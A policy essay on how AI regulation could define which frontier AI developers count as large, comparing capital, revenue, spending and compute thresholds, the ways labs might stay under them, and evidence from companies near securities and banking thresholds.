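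Physical evidence is therefore most useful for checking a claim somebody has already made. If a lab reports that it rents 300 megawatts at a named site and the images show an empty field, the regulator knows something is wrong.

### The Commerce Department's unfinished reporting rule

The US government came close to collecting this information directly. In September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control agency, proposed a rule titled *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). Companies would have reported every quarter, including on their plans for the next six months.

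Akin Gump's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters* (2024) describes a proposal that would have required developers to report models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Companies would also have had to report computing clusters that could perform at least 10^20 operations a second and whose chips were connected at 300 gigabits a second or faster.

Reaching the second threshold, 10^20 operations a second, takes about 100,000 H100s running in 16-bit arithmetic, and renting that many at $2.60 an hour each would cost about $2.3 billion a year. The 29,000-chip lab would not have to report its cluster, but it would have to report its training run up to six months before the run began. The state laws impose duties later, only once training has started.

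Cost is a weak objection to this rule. If the reports took three full-time employees at $300,000 a year each, they would cost $900,000 a year, or about 0.5% of the cost of a single training run at the threshold. Confidentiality is a better objection, since a lab's plans for the next six months would be very valuable to its rivals and to foreign spies. The agency could keep the reports secret, but it would then have to protect a file containing every leading lab's plans.

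The rule would have applied only to "covered U.S. persons", according to Steptoe's *BIS Proposes New Reporting Requirements for Advanced AI Models and Computing Clusters*. If an American lab had rented chips from a foreign company, the lab would have had to report its own training, but the foreign owner might not have had to report the cluster, which would have left the agency without a second source.

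FR Tracker's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* records that public comments on the proposed reporting rule closed on 11 October 2024. President Donald Trump revoked the executive order behind the proposal in January 2025. The proposal also relied on the Defense Production Act, so the government may have had other legal grounds to continue. As of early December 2026, the agency appears not to have issued a final rule.

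### Records from cloud companies and chip sellers

Cloud companies already know who pays them and how many chips each customer uses. A regulator that required them to report large customers could compare their reports with the labs' own. To hide a contract, a lab would then need its cloud provider to report the same false figure.

California's vetoed SB 1047 would have made operators of large clusters identify any customer who used enough computing to train a covered model. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have made American cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers and report some of their large training runs. The department doesn't appear to have finalized the rule. It would not have covered an American lab that rented from an American cloud company, which is the usual arrangement for the labs in question.

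A size test needs only the customer's name, the amount of computing and the length of the contract, all of which are on the invoice. Cloud companies could object that they often don't know what a customer does with the chips, but that matters less for a test of size. They could also object that foreign rivals would attract customers by promising secrecy. If the law also applied to labs, an American lab that moved its computing abroad would still have to report the contract.

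Global Data Center Hub reports that more than 1.3 gigawatts of CoreWeave's contracted power is outside the United States, including in India, Indonesia and Spain. Because CoreWeave is an American company, a US law could require it to report its customers at those sites too. It would be much harder to make a private company based in Indonesia do the same.

Chip sales leave records too, but the government mainly collects them for exports. In January 2025 the Commerce Department published a framework that extended export licensing for advanced chips worldwide. Four months later it told officials not to enforce the framework, according to BTW Media's *US withdraws proposed rule on AI chip export controls*. The department then drafted a replacement, which it withdrew on 13 March 2026. PYMNTS reports that licensing decisions under the draft would have depended partly on how much computing power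 the end user wanted. A regulator applying a compute test would need similar information. Freifeld, a Reuters journalist, reports that a former official attributed the withdrawal to disagreements within the administration, while people who had seen the draft thought it quite burdensome.

Neither framework would have recorded a sale from Nvidia to a lab in California, because the chips would not have left the country. A domestic register of chip sales would cover such a sale, but chipmakers often sell to server manufacturers and cloud companies rather than to labs. In those cases the register would show only the first buyer, and someone would have to trace the chips from there.

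The table judges each source by California's criteria for a good definition.

| Source | How early? | How simple? | Can anyone but the lab verify its computing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suppliers' accounts | Up to about four months after signing | Hard to separate one customer | Only for the very largest customers |
| Form 8-K | Four business days after signing, when one is required | Simple | Yes, if the supplier gives the name and value |
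| Public announcements | On signing, or before | Simple to read, hard to compare | Rarely |
| Permits and satellite images | Often a year before the chips run | Needs specialists | The building, but usually not the tenant |
| Reports from developers and cluster owners | Up to six months before training | Simple once the law defines the threshold | The regulator can, with a second source |
| Cloud companies' customer records | On signing | Fairly simple | Yes, the regulator can |
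| Chip-sale records | On sale or export | Hard when chips pass through several companies | Often only as far as the first buyer |

Customer records from cloud companies are the best source overall. They identify the tenant, which satellite images can't do, and they include small contracts that can't be picked out of a supplier's published total. Their main weakness is poor coverage of private foreign suppliers. A regulator could reduce this gap by making the lab responsible for the evidence. Auditors often ask a company's bank to confirm its balance directly. Similarly, a lab that rented chips from a private company abroad could be required to have the supplier send a signed statement of the contract's value and length directly to the regulator.

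## How could a lab stay under the line, and what would stop it?

A lab could stay under a $1 billion line without giving up any computing power, because each indicator measures one way of paying for chips and the lab can choose another. Suppose a lab wants chips worth $1.2 billion, and the law has separate $1 billion lines for money raised by selling shares, development spending over 36 months, and binding compute commitments. The table shows the lab's totals after three years. It leaves out interest and salaries, and assumes the lab sells shares to pay any rent.

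| How the lab gets the chips | Shares sold | Spending over 36 months | Largest binding commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sells shares and buys the chips | $1.2 billion | $1.2 billion | $1.2 billion |
| Borrows and buys the chips | None | $1.2 billion | $1.2 billion |
| Leases them for five years at $300 million a year | $900 million | $900 million | $1.5 billion |
| Rents them month by month at $30 million | $1.08 billion | $1.08 billion | $30 million |
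| Splits the work equally with a company it doesn't control | $600 million | $600 million | $600 million |

Only splitting the work keeps the lab under all three lines. Renting by the month delays when it crosses a line, since its spending doesn't pass $1 billion until the 34th month.

According to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?*, some observers fear that companies will arrange their operations to stay below California's $500 million revenue line. No AI lab is known to have done this, so the best evidence comes from companies near other legal thresholds.

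### What companies do near other thresholds

Since 2004, many listed US companies have had to pay an outside auditor to check their internal financial controls, under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Companies with a public float below $75 million are exempt. (Public float is the market value of the shares that insiders don't own.)

*Unintended Consequences of Granting Small Firms Exemptions from Securities Regulation* (Gao, Wu and Zimmerman, 2008) used 6,946 yearly observations of small companies from before and after the act to compare exempt companies with similar ones that had already crossed the $75 million line. Companies that had crossed had little reason to hold their float down, because they couldn't regain the exemption until their float and revenue had both been below $25 million for two years. After the act, exempt companies became 8.5 percentage points more likely, relative to the others,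 to have a float under $75 million a year later. They invested less, paid more cash to shareholders and released more bad news in the quarter before the annual test date.

*Estimating Firms' Responses to Securities Regulation Using a Bunching Approach* (Dharmapala, 2023) reports that Iliev (2010) noticed the same clustering among 301 companies. Iliev wanted to compare companies just above the line with those just below it, but companies that had held down their float would have distorted the comparison. Iliev therefore used each company's 2002 float, from before the rule, to predict its 2004 float.

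Ewens, Xiao and Xu (2022), in *Regulatory Costs of Being Public*, studied lines at $25 million, $75 million and $700 million. Companies clustered below each line in the years when it applied, but not in other years or at values with no legal meaning. Unlike Gao and colleagues, they found no change in investment. Companies just below a line had mostly replaced shares with debt.

Weber and Yang report a similar switch in *The Debt-Equity Choice When Securities Regulations are Scaled by Equity Values* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2016). Among companies that raised outside money, those under the $75 million line became about 19 percentage points less likely than those above it to sell shares rather than borrow. They also used slightly more leases.

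The overall effect was fairly small. Dharmapala expected 1,121 observations just below $75 million between 2003 and 2015 and found 151 more, with almost no excess after 2009. This could mean the audit rule was cheap to follow or that holding down a company's float was expensive.

Banks react to thresholds too. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 added several duties for banks with more than $10 billion in assets. *Fear of $10 Billion* (2016), from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York's Liberty Street Economics, found that among banks with between $9 billion and $11 billion, the share below $10 billion rose from 48% before the act to 77% after it. Banks just under the line also became less likely to cross it and stay above it for a year, doing so in 25 of 167 cases before the act and 16 of 217 after it.

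Bouwman, Hu and Johnson (2018), in *Differential bank behaviors around the Dodd–Frank Act size thresholds*, found that banks just below the thresholds increased their lending more slowly. But *Accounting-based thresholds and growth decisions in the banking industry* shows that banks grew faster again as they crossed, mainly by buying other banks. A bank that has to accept the extra duties may as well become much larger.

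Banks also seem to cluster more below a line when crossing it changes their duties more. In 2019 regulators replaced a single $50 billion line for large banks with several higher ones. The Cleveland Fed's *The Effect of Size Thresholds on Large Banks* (2026) finds that clustering then weakened at $50 billion and appeared at $100 billion. It was weaker at $250 billion, where the rules mostly tighten existing duties instead of adding new ones. Several banks still crossed each line.

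### Would AI labs do the same?

Probably only labs close to the line would try to stay under it. Ewens and colleagues estimate that staying below $75 million was worthwhile for companies whose float would otherwise have been up to about $95 million, and that staying below $700 million was worthwhile up to about $838 million. If labs behaved the same way, those that would otherwise raise up to $1.2 billion or $1.3 billion would have reason to stay under a $1 billion line, but a lab planning a $2 billion round wouldn't halve it to avoid an audit.

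Companies may avoid rules even when compliance costs are low. The company with a natural float of $95 million was avoiding rules that would have cost it about $122,000 a year, or 0.13% of its float. The same share of $1 billion is $1.3 million a year, and a safety framework and an independent audit could easily cost that much. *Regulatory costs of being public* (Ewens, Xiao and Xu, 2024), the published version of the study, estimates the cost at 1.2% to 1.8% of market value for companies near the lines.

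Lawmakers should be careful with labs' own estimates of what regulation would cost them. *Watch what they do, not what they say* (Alvero, Ando and Xiao, 2021) used the clustering of banks just below $10 billion in assets to estimate that the rules starting at that size cost the equivalent of 0.41% of annual profits. Banks' own estimates were usually much higher.

Labs have stronger reasons than most companies to cross a line. According to Columbia Business School's account of the research, companies cross when access to capital is worth more to them than the cost of the rules. Labs compete for researchers and chips, and a large funding round helps them get both. Labs also raise money in large rounds. Thinking Machines Lab's first was $2 billion, which would have taken it from far below a $1 billion line to far above it.

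A regulator might never know how common avoidance was. Liberty Street Economics found no systematic evidence of avoidance at the $50 billion line because only a handful of banks were near it, and there are even fewer frontier labs. The regulator would have to look at individual deals.

In *Regulatory Tripwires*, Zywicki (2026) sees distortions like these as a general fault of size thresholds. Lawmakers could remove the incentive to stay under the threshold by giving every frontier developer the same duties, but then the smallest ones would also have to pay for audits. Keeping a threshold and closing the cheapest ways to avoid it seems better than having no threshold.

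### Delayed rounds and loans

Delay works best against a test that covers only one day or one year. Suppose a lab sells $900 million of shares in November 2027 and another $900 million in January 2028. It stays under a line of $1 billion per calendar year, but under a 36-month window its total reaches $1.8 billion in January. The drawback of a long window is that it can keep a lab covered for years after it stops raising money.

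Checking the total every month, as the FRONTIER Act does with spending, also helps, because a lab then gains little by changing its behaviour around one date. Companies near the public float thresholds, for example, released more bad news in the quarter when the SEC measured their float, but not in the next one.

If a test counts only money raised by selling shares, a lab could stay under the line by borrowing instead. Counting debt as well would prevent this, and Congress has done so before. The JOBS Act of 2012 lets newly listed companies use lighter reporting rules for up to five years. They lose this right early if their revenue or public float grows too large, or if they issue more than $1 billion of non-convertible debt within three years.

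A rule that counts debt could count refinanced loans twice. If a lab repays a $600 million loan with a new $600 million loan, adding the two gives $1.2 billion, although the lab never owed more than $600 million at once. Counting the largest amount the lab owed at any time during the window would avoid this.

Loans are also an expensive way for a lab with no sales to stay under the line. xAI paid 12.5% interest on some of its debt. At that rate, borrowing $500 million would cost $62.5 million a year, far more than an audit. A lab might still borrow because its owners don't want to give up shares, so the law should count debt whatever the reason for borrowing.

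### The company that buys chips for xAI

Leasing is a more practical route, and xAI's leases show how it works. Valor Equity Partners, an investment firm that has long backed Musk's companies, set up a separate fund to buy Nvidia chips and lease them to an xAI subsidiary. tED magazine's *Apollo Backs $5.4B Valor and xAI Data Center Transaction* describes a $5.4 billion purchase of computing equipment. Funds managed by the investment company Apollo led $3.5 billion of the financing, and Nvidia also invested. Techzine's *Apollo and xAI close in on $3.4 billion deal for Nvidia chips* reports that Apollo was later close to lending another $3.4 billion to a similar vehicle.

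The arrangement had an ordinary business purpose. xAI wanted to own most of its data centres but couldn't pay for all of them itself, according to *Musk’s xAI pursuing $20 billion Nvidia chips lease deal* (2025). There is no sign that AI regulation played any part, and xAI was far above any likely threshold anyway.

A smaller lab with the same structure would be hard to classify. The investors' money goes to the fund, so it doesn't appear in the lab's capital raised. The fund isn't an affiliate of the lab if somebody else controls it. A lab that leases its chips for $300 million a year may also never pass the FRONTIER Act's $1 billion spending line, which it would pass at once if it bought them for $1.2 billion.

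The accounts don't settle the matter either. Roytburg (2026), in *Elon Musk’s best friend could make more than $100 billion*, reports that xAI's subsidiary signed three leases with Valor that oblige it to pay close to $20 billion. SpaceX, now xAI's parent, guarantees the payments. In a normal sale and leaseback, a company sells equipment and rents it back from the buyer. World Auto Forum's *SpaceX reveals Musk company links, from Cybertrucks and jets to stock investments* confirms that SpaceX's filing treated some of these deals as "failed" sales. According to Roytburg, the accounts recorded a loan of about $9 billion because the subsidiary had kept control of the chips.

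The same chips might have appeared in the accounts only as rent if the terms had been slightly different. The FRONTIER Act's rule of ignoring accounting treatment helps only partly, because it doesn't count rent before the year it is due.

The simplest fix is to count all the rent a lab is committed to paying when it signs the lease. In the example, that is $1.5 billion. This is $300 million more than the price of the chips because it includes the owner's financing costs and profit, but the figure is in the lab's own contract. Counting the purchase price would be more accurate, but the lab might not know what the owner paid. Under either method, the regulator must not count the rent again when the lab pays it.

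### Renting by the month

A lab can also avoid a large commitment by keeping the right to end its contract early. Anthropic's contract for xAI's data centres runs until May 2029 at $1.25 billion a month, but SpaceWar reports that either company can end it on 90 days' notice. Three years of payments would come to $45 billion, while the notice period means each company is bound for only about $3.75 billion at a time.

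For rolling contracts, it is safer for a regulator to count what the lab has spent than to treat every contract as if it lasted a year. If the regulator assumed a full year, a lab that rented $100 million of computing for one month and then stopped would count as having a $1.2 billion commitment.

A 36-month spending line can be slow to cover a lab. If a lab rents compute for $30 million a month, the line covers it only in its 34th month. Adding a second line of $333 million over 12 months would keep the same average rate and cover that lab in its 12th month. But one year of unusually high spending could then bring in a lab that normally spends much less.

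### Companies that are not quite affiliates

The most thorough way to stay under every line is to spread the work over several companies. Financial technology companies (fintechs) do something similar with banks. US law caps the debit card fees that banks with more than $10 billion in assets can charge merchants. The International Center for Law & Economics (2026) reports that many fintechs keep higher fees by working through smaller partner banks. The arrangement works as long as no single partner exceeds $10 billion.

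A lab could have one company generate its data and another run its experiments, and train only the final model itself. If the same owner controls all three, an affiliate rule adds their figures together. But the July text of the FRONTIER Act mentions only control "through an intermediary", while the SEC's definition, which CLS Blue Sky Blog quotes, covers a person who controls another "directly, or indirectly through one or more intermediaries".

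| Relationship | Affiliates under the FRONTIER Act, read literally? | Affiliates under the SEC's wording? |
|---|---|---|
| A parent owns a lab directly | No | Yes |
| A parent owns a holding company, which owns a lab | Yes | Yes |
| One parent directly owns two labs | Unclear | Yes |
| A lab leases chips from a fund that somebody else controls | No | No |

The literal reading gives odd results. Suppose a company with $10 billion in revenue owns a lab with no sales. If a holding company sits between them, the parent's revenue counts and the lab meets the bill's revenue test. If the parent removes the holding company, its revenue no longer counts and the lab doesn't meet the test. A court might decide that Congress can't have meant this, but Congress could easily avoid the argument by copying the SEC's wording.

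The bill doesn't define "control" either. Gao and colleagues quote an SEC explanation of control as the power to direct a company's management and policies, whether through voting shares, "by contract, or otherwise". That definition would cover a lab that ran a leasing fund through a management contract without owning any of it. It would also cause disputes about investors who can veto some of a lab's decisions but not direct the rest.

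Companies may use any discretion the definition leaves them. Dharmapala describes a study by Gao (2016) of 716 companies near the $75 million line. Those facing higher audit costs counted more shares as belonging to affiliates, which lowered their reported float. Labs would instead have an incentive to report fewer affiliates, because each one raises their total.

The July text would make large frontier developers disclose their owners. A privately held developer would have to list everyone who holds a stake of at least 5% or has held one in the past five years. This would help a regulator find hidden affiliates, but only labs that already count as large would have to file the list, a flaw it shares with the ownership statements in New York and Illinois.

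Even a good affiliate rule doesn't cover companies with separate owners. If a lab pays a partner for development work, the payment counts as the lab's spending, but if the partner funds its own experiments and shares the results, the lab spends nothing on them. Lawmakers could add together the development spending of companies that have agreed to build a model jointly and share the rights to it. That rule could also cover ordinary research partnerships, so lawmakers might apply it only to partners that each spend more than, say, $100 million.

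### A general anti-evasion clause

Lawmakers can't predict every structure, so they could also let the regulator ignore any arrangement whose main purpose is to keep a lab below a threshold. The FRONTIER Act's definitions and threshold rules have no such clause. Under a similar principle in US tax law, some deals bring tax benefits only if they meaningfully change the taxpayer's economic position and have a substantial purpose apart from tax.

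A clause like this would work well against a deal with no other plausible purpose, such as a lab returning $50 million to its investors the day before a test date and taking it back the day after. It would work badly against leasing, because a lab that copied xAI's structure could give the same ordinary reason for it. The regulator would then have to prove the executives' motive, which would be unnecessary if the rent simply counted toward the line.

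The clause would also make the law less predictable for honest labs, and California wants developers to know early whether they are covered. A lab could ask the regulator for a ruling before it signs a deal, and the regulator would have 30 days to answer. These rulings would take staff time, but few labs would be near a line in any year. The clause is worth having as a backstop, as long as lawmakers don't use it as a reason to leave known gaps open.

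### Inflated rounds and secret ones

Labs also have reasons to make their funding look larger, since a big total can impress recruits, customers and suppliers. Bloomberg's *xAI to Raise $20 Billion After Nvidia and Others Boost Round* (October 2025) reported a total that included equity and debt in the separate company that would buy the chips. Verdict put the split at about $7.5 billion of equity and up to $12.5 billion of debt. The debt was secured on the chips, not on xAI's other assets. A regulator who added the whole $20 billion to xAI's capital, and then counted the chip leases as a compute commitment, would count much of the money twice.

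If the law counted announcements, labs would have a reason to stop exaggerating them but also to stop making them, which is another argument for counting contracts instead.

A few labs might want to be above the line. Dharmapala points out companies could cluster just above a threshold if regulation made investors trust them more, although the companies in the study clustered below it. Brookings reports that some investors see good governance as a sign that a startup is ready to grow. A lab that wants this reputation can voluntarily publish a safety framework and hire an auditor, so it doesn't need to inflate its funding.

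Secrecy is a more serious worry. Many startups already avoid filing Form D, and a funding test would give labs near the line another reason not to disclose funding rounds. Journalists and commercial databases would then have less to report, so outsiders would find it harder to check the regulator's decisions.

If every frontier developer had to send its funding contracts to the regulator in confidence, a lab couldn't stay under the line just by keeping a round out of the news. The law could also require investors to report any investment of more than $100 million in a frontier developer. A lab could then hide a large round only if its investors were willing to file false reports too.

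## Which combination of tests would classify labs best?

A lab can often avoid one kind of threshold by paying for its chips in a different way, so it makes sense to combine several tests. If the heavier duties apply only to labs that meet every threshold, a lab can avoid them by staying below one. If meeting any one threshold is enough, the law covers more companies that don't train frontier models.

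The best arrangement probably has two stages. A large funding round or compute contract would trigger only a short confidential report. Heavier duties would then depend on what the company was training and how much it had spent.

### Five invented firms

Each of these firms exposes a weakness in a different test, so the reasons for the mistakes matter more than their number. Revenue includes affiliates' sales.

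| Firm | Raised from investors and lenders | Revenue | AI development spending over 36 months | Has trained, or begun training, a model above 10^26? | Should it be large? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-revenue lab | $3 billion | None | $1.2 billion | Yes | Yes |
| Company that builds on others' models | $2 billion | $300 million a year | $1.1 billion | No | No |
| Cloud provider | $12 billion | $8 billion a year | None, since its chips serve customers | No | No |
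| Lab inside a large group | None | $80 billion a year | $6 billion | Yes | Yes |
| University consortium | None | $30 million a year in grants | $90 million in cash, plus donated computing worth $1.1 billion | Yes | Yes |

The consortium is the debatable case. It has little cash, but it controls about as much compute as the pre-revenue lab, and its model could be just as dangerous.

A law could combine the tests in four ways:

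- Replace revenue with a single line, set at either $1 billion of capital raised or $1 billion of development spending over 36 months.
- Require both revenue above $50 million and spending of at least $1 billion over 36 months, as in the July version of the FRONTIER Act.
- Accept either revenue above $500 million in a year or spending of at least $1 billion over 36 months.
- Ask for a report first. Any company that raises more than $500 million, or obtains computing worth more than that, reports to the regulator. The heavier duties apply only if it is training a frontier model and has used at least $1 billion of money and computing on development over 36 months.

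| Firm | Capital only | Spending only | Revenue and spending | Revenue or spending | Report first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-revenue lab | Large | Large | Not large (wrong) | Large | Large |
| Company that builds on others' models | Large (wrong) | Large (wrong) | Large (wrong) | Large (wrong) | Report only |
| Cloud provider | Large (wrong) | Not large | Not large | Large (wrong) | Report only |
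| Lab inside a large group | Not large (wrong) | Large | Large | Large | Large |
| University consortium | Not large (wrong) | Not large (wrong) | Not large (wrong) | Not large (wrong) | Large |
| Mistakes | 4 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 0, but 2 unneeded reports |
| Mistakes if a firm must also pass the 10^26 test | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0, but 2 unneeded reports |

### Why each design makes its mistakes

Capital raised is the worst test because it depends on where a firm's money comes from rather than what the firm does with it. The group's lab is funded by its parent's profits and the consortium by gifts, so neither has raised capital. The cloud provider and the company that builds on others' models have raised plenty of it but don't train frontier models.

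A spending test wrongly covers the second company because the FRONTIER Act's definition includes work on any kind of AI. A sensible reading excludes the cloud provider, but a literal one could include chips it buys for its customers, because the U.S. House text counts amounts "attributable to" AI training without specifying whose training. Congress could fix this by limiting the definition to work that a company does for itself or pays others to do.

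The 10^26 test excludes both of these firms, though perhaps less clearly than the table implies. The bill counts the operations in the original training run as well as any fine-tuning a developer applies to "a preceding foundation model". If a company downloads an open model that took 2 × 10^26 operations to train and fine-tunes it for a day, the adapted model is over the threshold, but it's unclear whether the company has "trained" a frontier model. Counting only the operations that a company ran or paid for would settle this.

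Requiring revenue as well as spending exempts the pre-revenue lab and could treat the consortium more harshly. Non-profits normally record grants as revenue, while companies don't record investors' money that way. If the bill followed those accounting practices, the consortium's $90 million of grants over three years would meet the revenue test, but the lab's $3 billion from investors would not. The consortium stays out of the large tier only because the value of its donated computing is missing.

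If the law counted donated computing at its market price, spending alone and "revenue or spending" would both classify all five firms correctly after the 10^26 test. Revenue is still worth keeping as an alternative because a developer could understate how much of its computing went into development and so report less than $1 billion in spending, while auditors have usually checked its sales. Keeping the states' $500 million revenue line would also ensure that every company they cover today kept its duties.

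Michigan's H.B. 4668 uses a different pair of tests. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, it would cover only developers that have spent more than $5 million on computing for a single model and more than $100 million on computing for all their models in the previous 12 months. The low first figure seems aimed at cheap but capable models like DeepSeek's R1, while the second excludes companies that have trained only one such model. Because neither test depends on sales, the bill would probably cover the pre-revenue lab. Whether it covered the consortium would again depend on how the law valued gifts.

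The report-first design classifies every firm correctly partly because it uses companies' answers about what they are training, which the other designs do not. But it too fails if a company lies or the regulator misreads the answer.

The regulator would therefore need the power to check. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a 2026 post from the Canary Institute, criticises the July bill for creating a reporting desk with no power to demand documents. It also notes that only the verification organisations for the top tier of roughly five companies must alert the Secretary of Commerce to an imminent catastrophic risk. The Secretary can stop any frontier developer but has no comparable early warning about those outside the top tier.

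A useful report could fit on two pages. It would list the company's funding and computing (including gifts of either), its largest training run so far, and any larger run planned for the next 12 months. The cloud provider would report that it trains no models, and the regulator would ask nothing more of it unless that changed. A lab with $3 billion that had not started training would have no heavier duties yet, but the regulator would know roughly when those duties were likely to begin.

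The trigger has to cover computing that a company or its affiliates build as well as computing they rent. Otherwise it could miss a lab inside a corporate group that designs its own chips, because such a group may never sign a contract for cloud computing.

### How a company could contest its classification

Some laws make a threshold less rigid by presuming that a company above it is covered unless the company proves otherwise. The European Union's AI Act applies this kind of presumption to models. Under Article 51, a general-purpose model "shall be presumed to have high impact capabilities" once its training has used more than 10^25 operations. Models with these capabilities are classed as having systemic risk, and their providers have the heaviest duties.

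Under Article 52, the developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks after the condition is met or "it becomes known that it will be met". The developer can include "sufficiently substantiated arguments" in the notification that its model, exceptionally, doesn't present systemic risks. If the Commission rejects them, the model remains classified as one with systemic risk.

The Act therefore puts the burden of proof on the developer, which knows the most about its model. A size test could work the same way. A law could presume that any company that has raised at least $1 billion in capital is a large frontier developer unless it shows that it neither trains general-purpose models nor plans to. The cloud provider and the company that builds on others' models could show this in a letter.

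But the word "exceptionally" suggests that few developers should succeed in rebutting the presumption, which would suit a capital test poorly because, in the table, capital alone wrongly covers as many firms as it wrongly misses. If companies often and rightly rebutted the presumption, it would be closer to a request for information, and it would be simpler to call it that.

A presumption also doesn't cover labs that a test misses. To regulate those labs, the regulator needs the power to designate developers that fall below the threshold.

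### Designating a lab below the line

The AI Act gives the Commission this power over models. The Commission can act on its own initiative or after "a qualified alert from the scientific panel", a group of independent experts. It must consider the criteria listed in an annex, including the model's size, training compute, estimated training cost, and number of users. The developer can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons.

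California considered a weaker measure in an earlier version of SB 53. Under a clause quoted by CSIS, if the attorney general found that "less well-resourced developers" might create substantial catastrophic risk, the attorney general had to send the legislature a proposal for managing it, but could not add those developers to the definition of a large developer without a new law. CSIS describes this as a slower and more democratic form of designation. It seems closer to a duty to write a report, since the attorney general could not have brought any additional developers under the bill. Legislators dropped the clause, along with a power to adjust the definition by regulation.

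The July FRONTIER Act has no designation power either, and its thresholds can only rise. The Canary Institute's post recommends letting the regulator lower the compute threshold. That would help with cheaper models but would also bring in every developer above the new threshold, including many harmless ones. Designation is more precise because the regulator can add one lab without affecting the others.

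Designation by officials is also less predictable than a threshold, which a lab can look up before it raises money. Published criteria, a chance to respond and 90 days to comply would reduce this uncertainty but not remove it. The regulator would also need good staff. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a LessWrong post, predicts that the July version of the bill would produce an "unprepared, underpowered office". Such an office might designate no labs, or choose one because it had been in the news.

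### Registering before training

Registration can help a regulator find labs only if labs must register before they qualify for the heavier duties. The July bill requires registration only afterwards, when a lab is already a large frontier developer. Such a developer "may not develop, deploy, or operate a frontier model" unless it has filed a current disclosure statement and paid a fee.

The fine for not registering is $10,000 a day, or $3.65 million a year. A lab with $3 billion could simply pay that to stay off the public list, although breaching the bill's other duties could cost it up to $1 million a day.

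The Canary Institute wants the registry to include every frontier developer, which would bring in the pre-revenue lab once it started its big training run. The AI Act's phrase "will be met" goes further, since a developer may know from its plans, before a run has finished, that it will pass the threshold. For a size test, lawmakers could tie registration to an earlier event, such as the day a company signs a compute contract worth more than $500 million. Signing would also trigger the confidential report, so one filing could meet both requirements.

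### The blueprint from Americans for Responsible Innovation

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a nonprofit that campaigns for AI safeguards, published a blueprint for a federal law in 2026 that does not use revenue as a test. The blueprint, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, would cover a developer that has trained, or started to train, a model with at least 10^26 operations and whose AI training costs over the past year totaled at least $100 million.

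This combination classifies most of the five firms correctly. It covers the group's lab and excludes the cloud provider and the company that builds on others' models. It probably covers the pre-revenue lab, which spends $400 million a year on development. It misses the consortium because the consortium spends only about $30 million a year in cash.

Whether the pre-revenue lab reaches the threshold depends on what "training" includes. Denain and Wu estimate that the final runs that produce released models take less than a quarter of a lab's research computing. If training means only those runs, even a quarter of the lab's $400 million would just reach the threshold, and a more typical share would fall below it. If training also includes experiments and failed runs, the lab is probably well above the threshold. The blueprint would need to define the term before Congress could use it.

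A run of 10^26 operations costs roughly $180 million at current rental prices for older chips, so the $100 million spending threshold rarely excludes a lab that has just completed one. The threshold mainly removes labs that have stopped frontier development. In 2030, a company that trained a frontier model in 2026 and then stopped would still count as having trained one, but it would no longer have spent $100 million in the past year.

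The blueprint would also cover how labs use their models internally, which matters most for a lab with no product. ARI wants government examiners to test models and inspect safety practices. It also wants developers to file confidential quarterly reports on how far they have automated their own research. The regulator would review the compute threshold on a fixed cycle and eventually replace it with a measure of capability.

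ARI was less happy with the FRONTIER Act. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, ARI objects that the July bill would displace state laws at once, while the private auditors it relies on would take years to set up. ARI also criticises the bill for leaving release decisions with developers and giving whistleblowers no way to report violations.

ARI's objections don't concern the revenue and spending thresholds, but the one about state laws bears on how serious it would be to miss a lab. Under the newer federal bills, a state could still impose heavier duties on that lab.

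### What each kind of mistake costs

There are few published estimates of what these duties would cost an AI lab. The closest evidence is Ewens and colleagues' work on listed companies, but their two estimates differ widely and neither applies directly to labs. An AI audit needs scarcer experts than a financial audit does, but much of its cost is fixed, so the cost should be smaller relative to the size of a $3 billion lab than to that of a small listed company.

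Since better figures aren't available, it helps to ask how much good a duty would have to do to justify its cost. The costs in the table are assumptions. The licence cost is for a lab that spends $400 million a year, waits 60 days for approval and wastes half its spending during the wait. The last column compares each cost with an incident that causes $1 billion of damage, the amount above which the state laws treat property damage as catastrophic.

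| Duty | Yearly cost to the firm | Cut in the yearly chance of a $1 billion incident that would equal the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Short confidential report | $200,000 | 0.02 percentage points |
| Safety framework and audit | $3 million | 0.3 percentage points |
| Licence with a 60-day wait | $33 million | 3.3 percentage points |

Suppose a $3 million audit cuts a real frontier lab's yearly chance of causing such an incident by one percentage point, preventing $10 million of expected damage. The net benefit of $7 million would cover the cost of two needless audits of start-ups. Alternatively, it would cover 35 needless reports, if collecting them was how the regulator found the lab.

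Nobody knows whether one percentage point is realistic. It could easily be too high for a lab still doing small experiments. But $1 billion is the bottom of the range for a catastrophe, and the benefit would be a hundred times larger for an incident that caused $100 billion of damage. The ratio between the duties is more reliable than the totals. A regulator can tolerate many more mistakes when it asks for a report than when it orders an audit.

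The burden also depends on the developer's finances. For the company that builds on others' models, $3 million is an annoying but manageable 1% of yearly revenue. For the consortium, it is a tenth of its cash, so it would make sense for whoever donated the computing to pay for the audit as well.

### From a report to a licence

If companies only have to file a short report, the trigger should be broad. Capital raised is a reasonable choice despite its four mistakes in the table, because a wrongly covered company only has to explain what it does. A $500 million threshold would cover many firms that train nothing, but it would usually cover developers before they could start a large training run. Letting either capital or compute trigger the requirement would also cover the group's lab and the consortium.

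The test for requiring an audit should be narrower. It should cover companies that have trained a frontier model, or begun to, and have passed either the revenue threshold or a spending threshold that includes donated computing. In rare cases, a regulator could also designate a company below these thresholds. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House's SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. Auditors will already be busy with that work, so every needless audit could delay a useful one.

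A licence is different because a mistake can stop a company's work, and can delay other companies if the regulator is short of staff. Suppose the regulator can examine ten models a year, and five labs submit two each. If a loose size test added five more companies with two models each, the regulator would have to double its staff, halve the time it spent on each model or make companies wait.

A lab's size is a poor reason to require a licence. The pre-revenue lab may be doing small experiments with its $3 billion, while a follower with a $50 million research budget may have reproduced a dangerous ability. The regulator should base the licence requirement on what a model can do, and use funding and compute contracts only to decide whose models to examine. It would also have to examine models before they are used internally, or labs with no product would escape examination.
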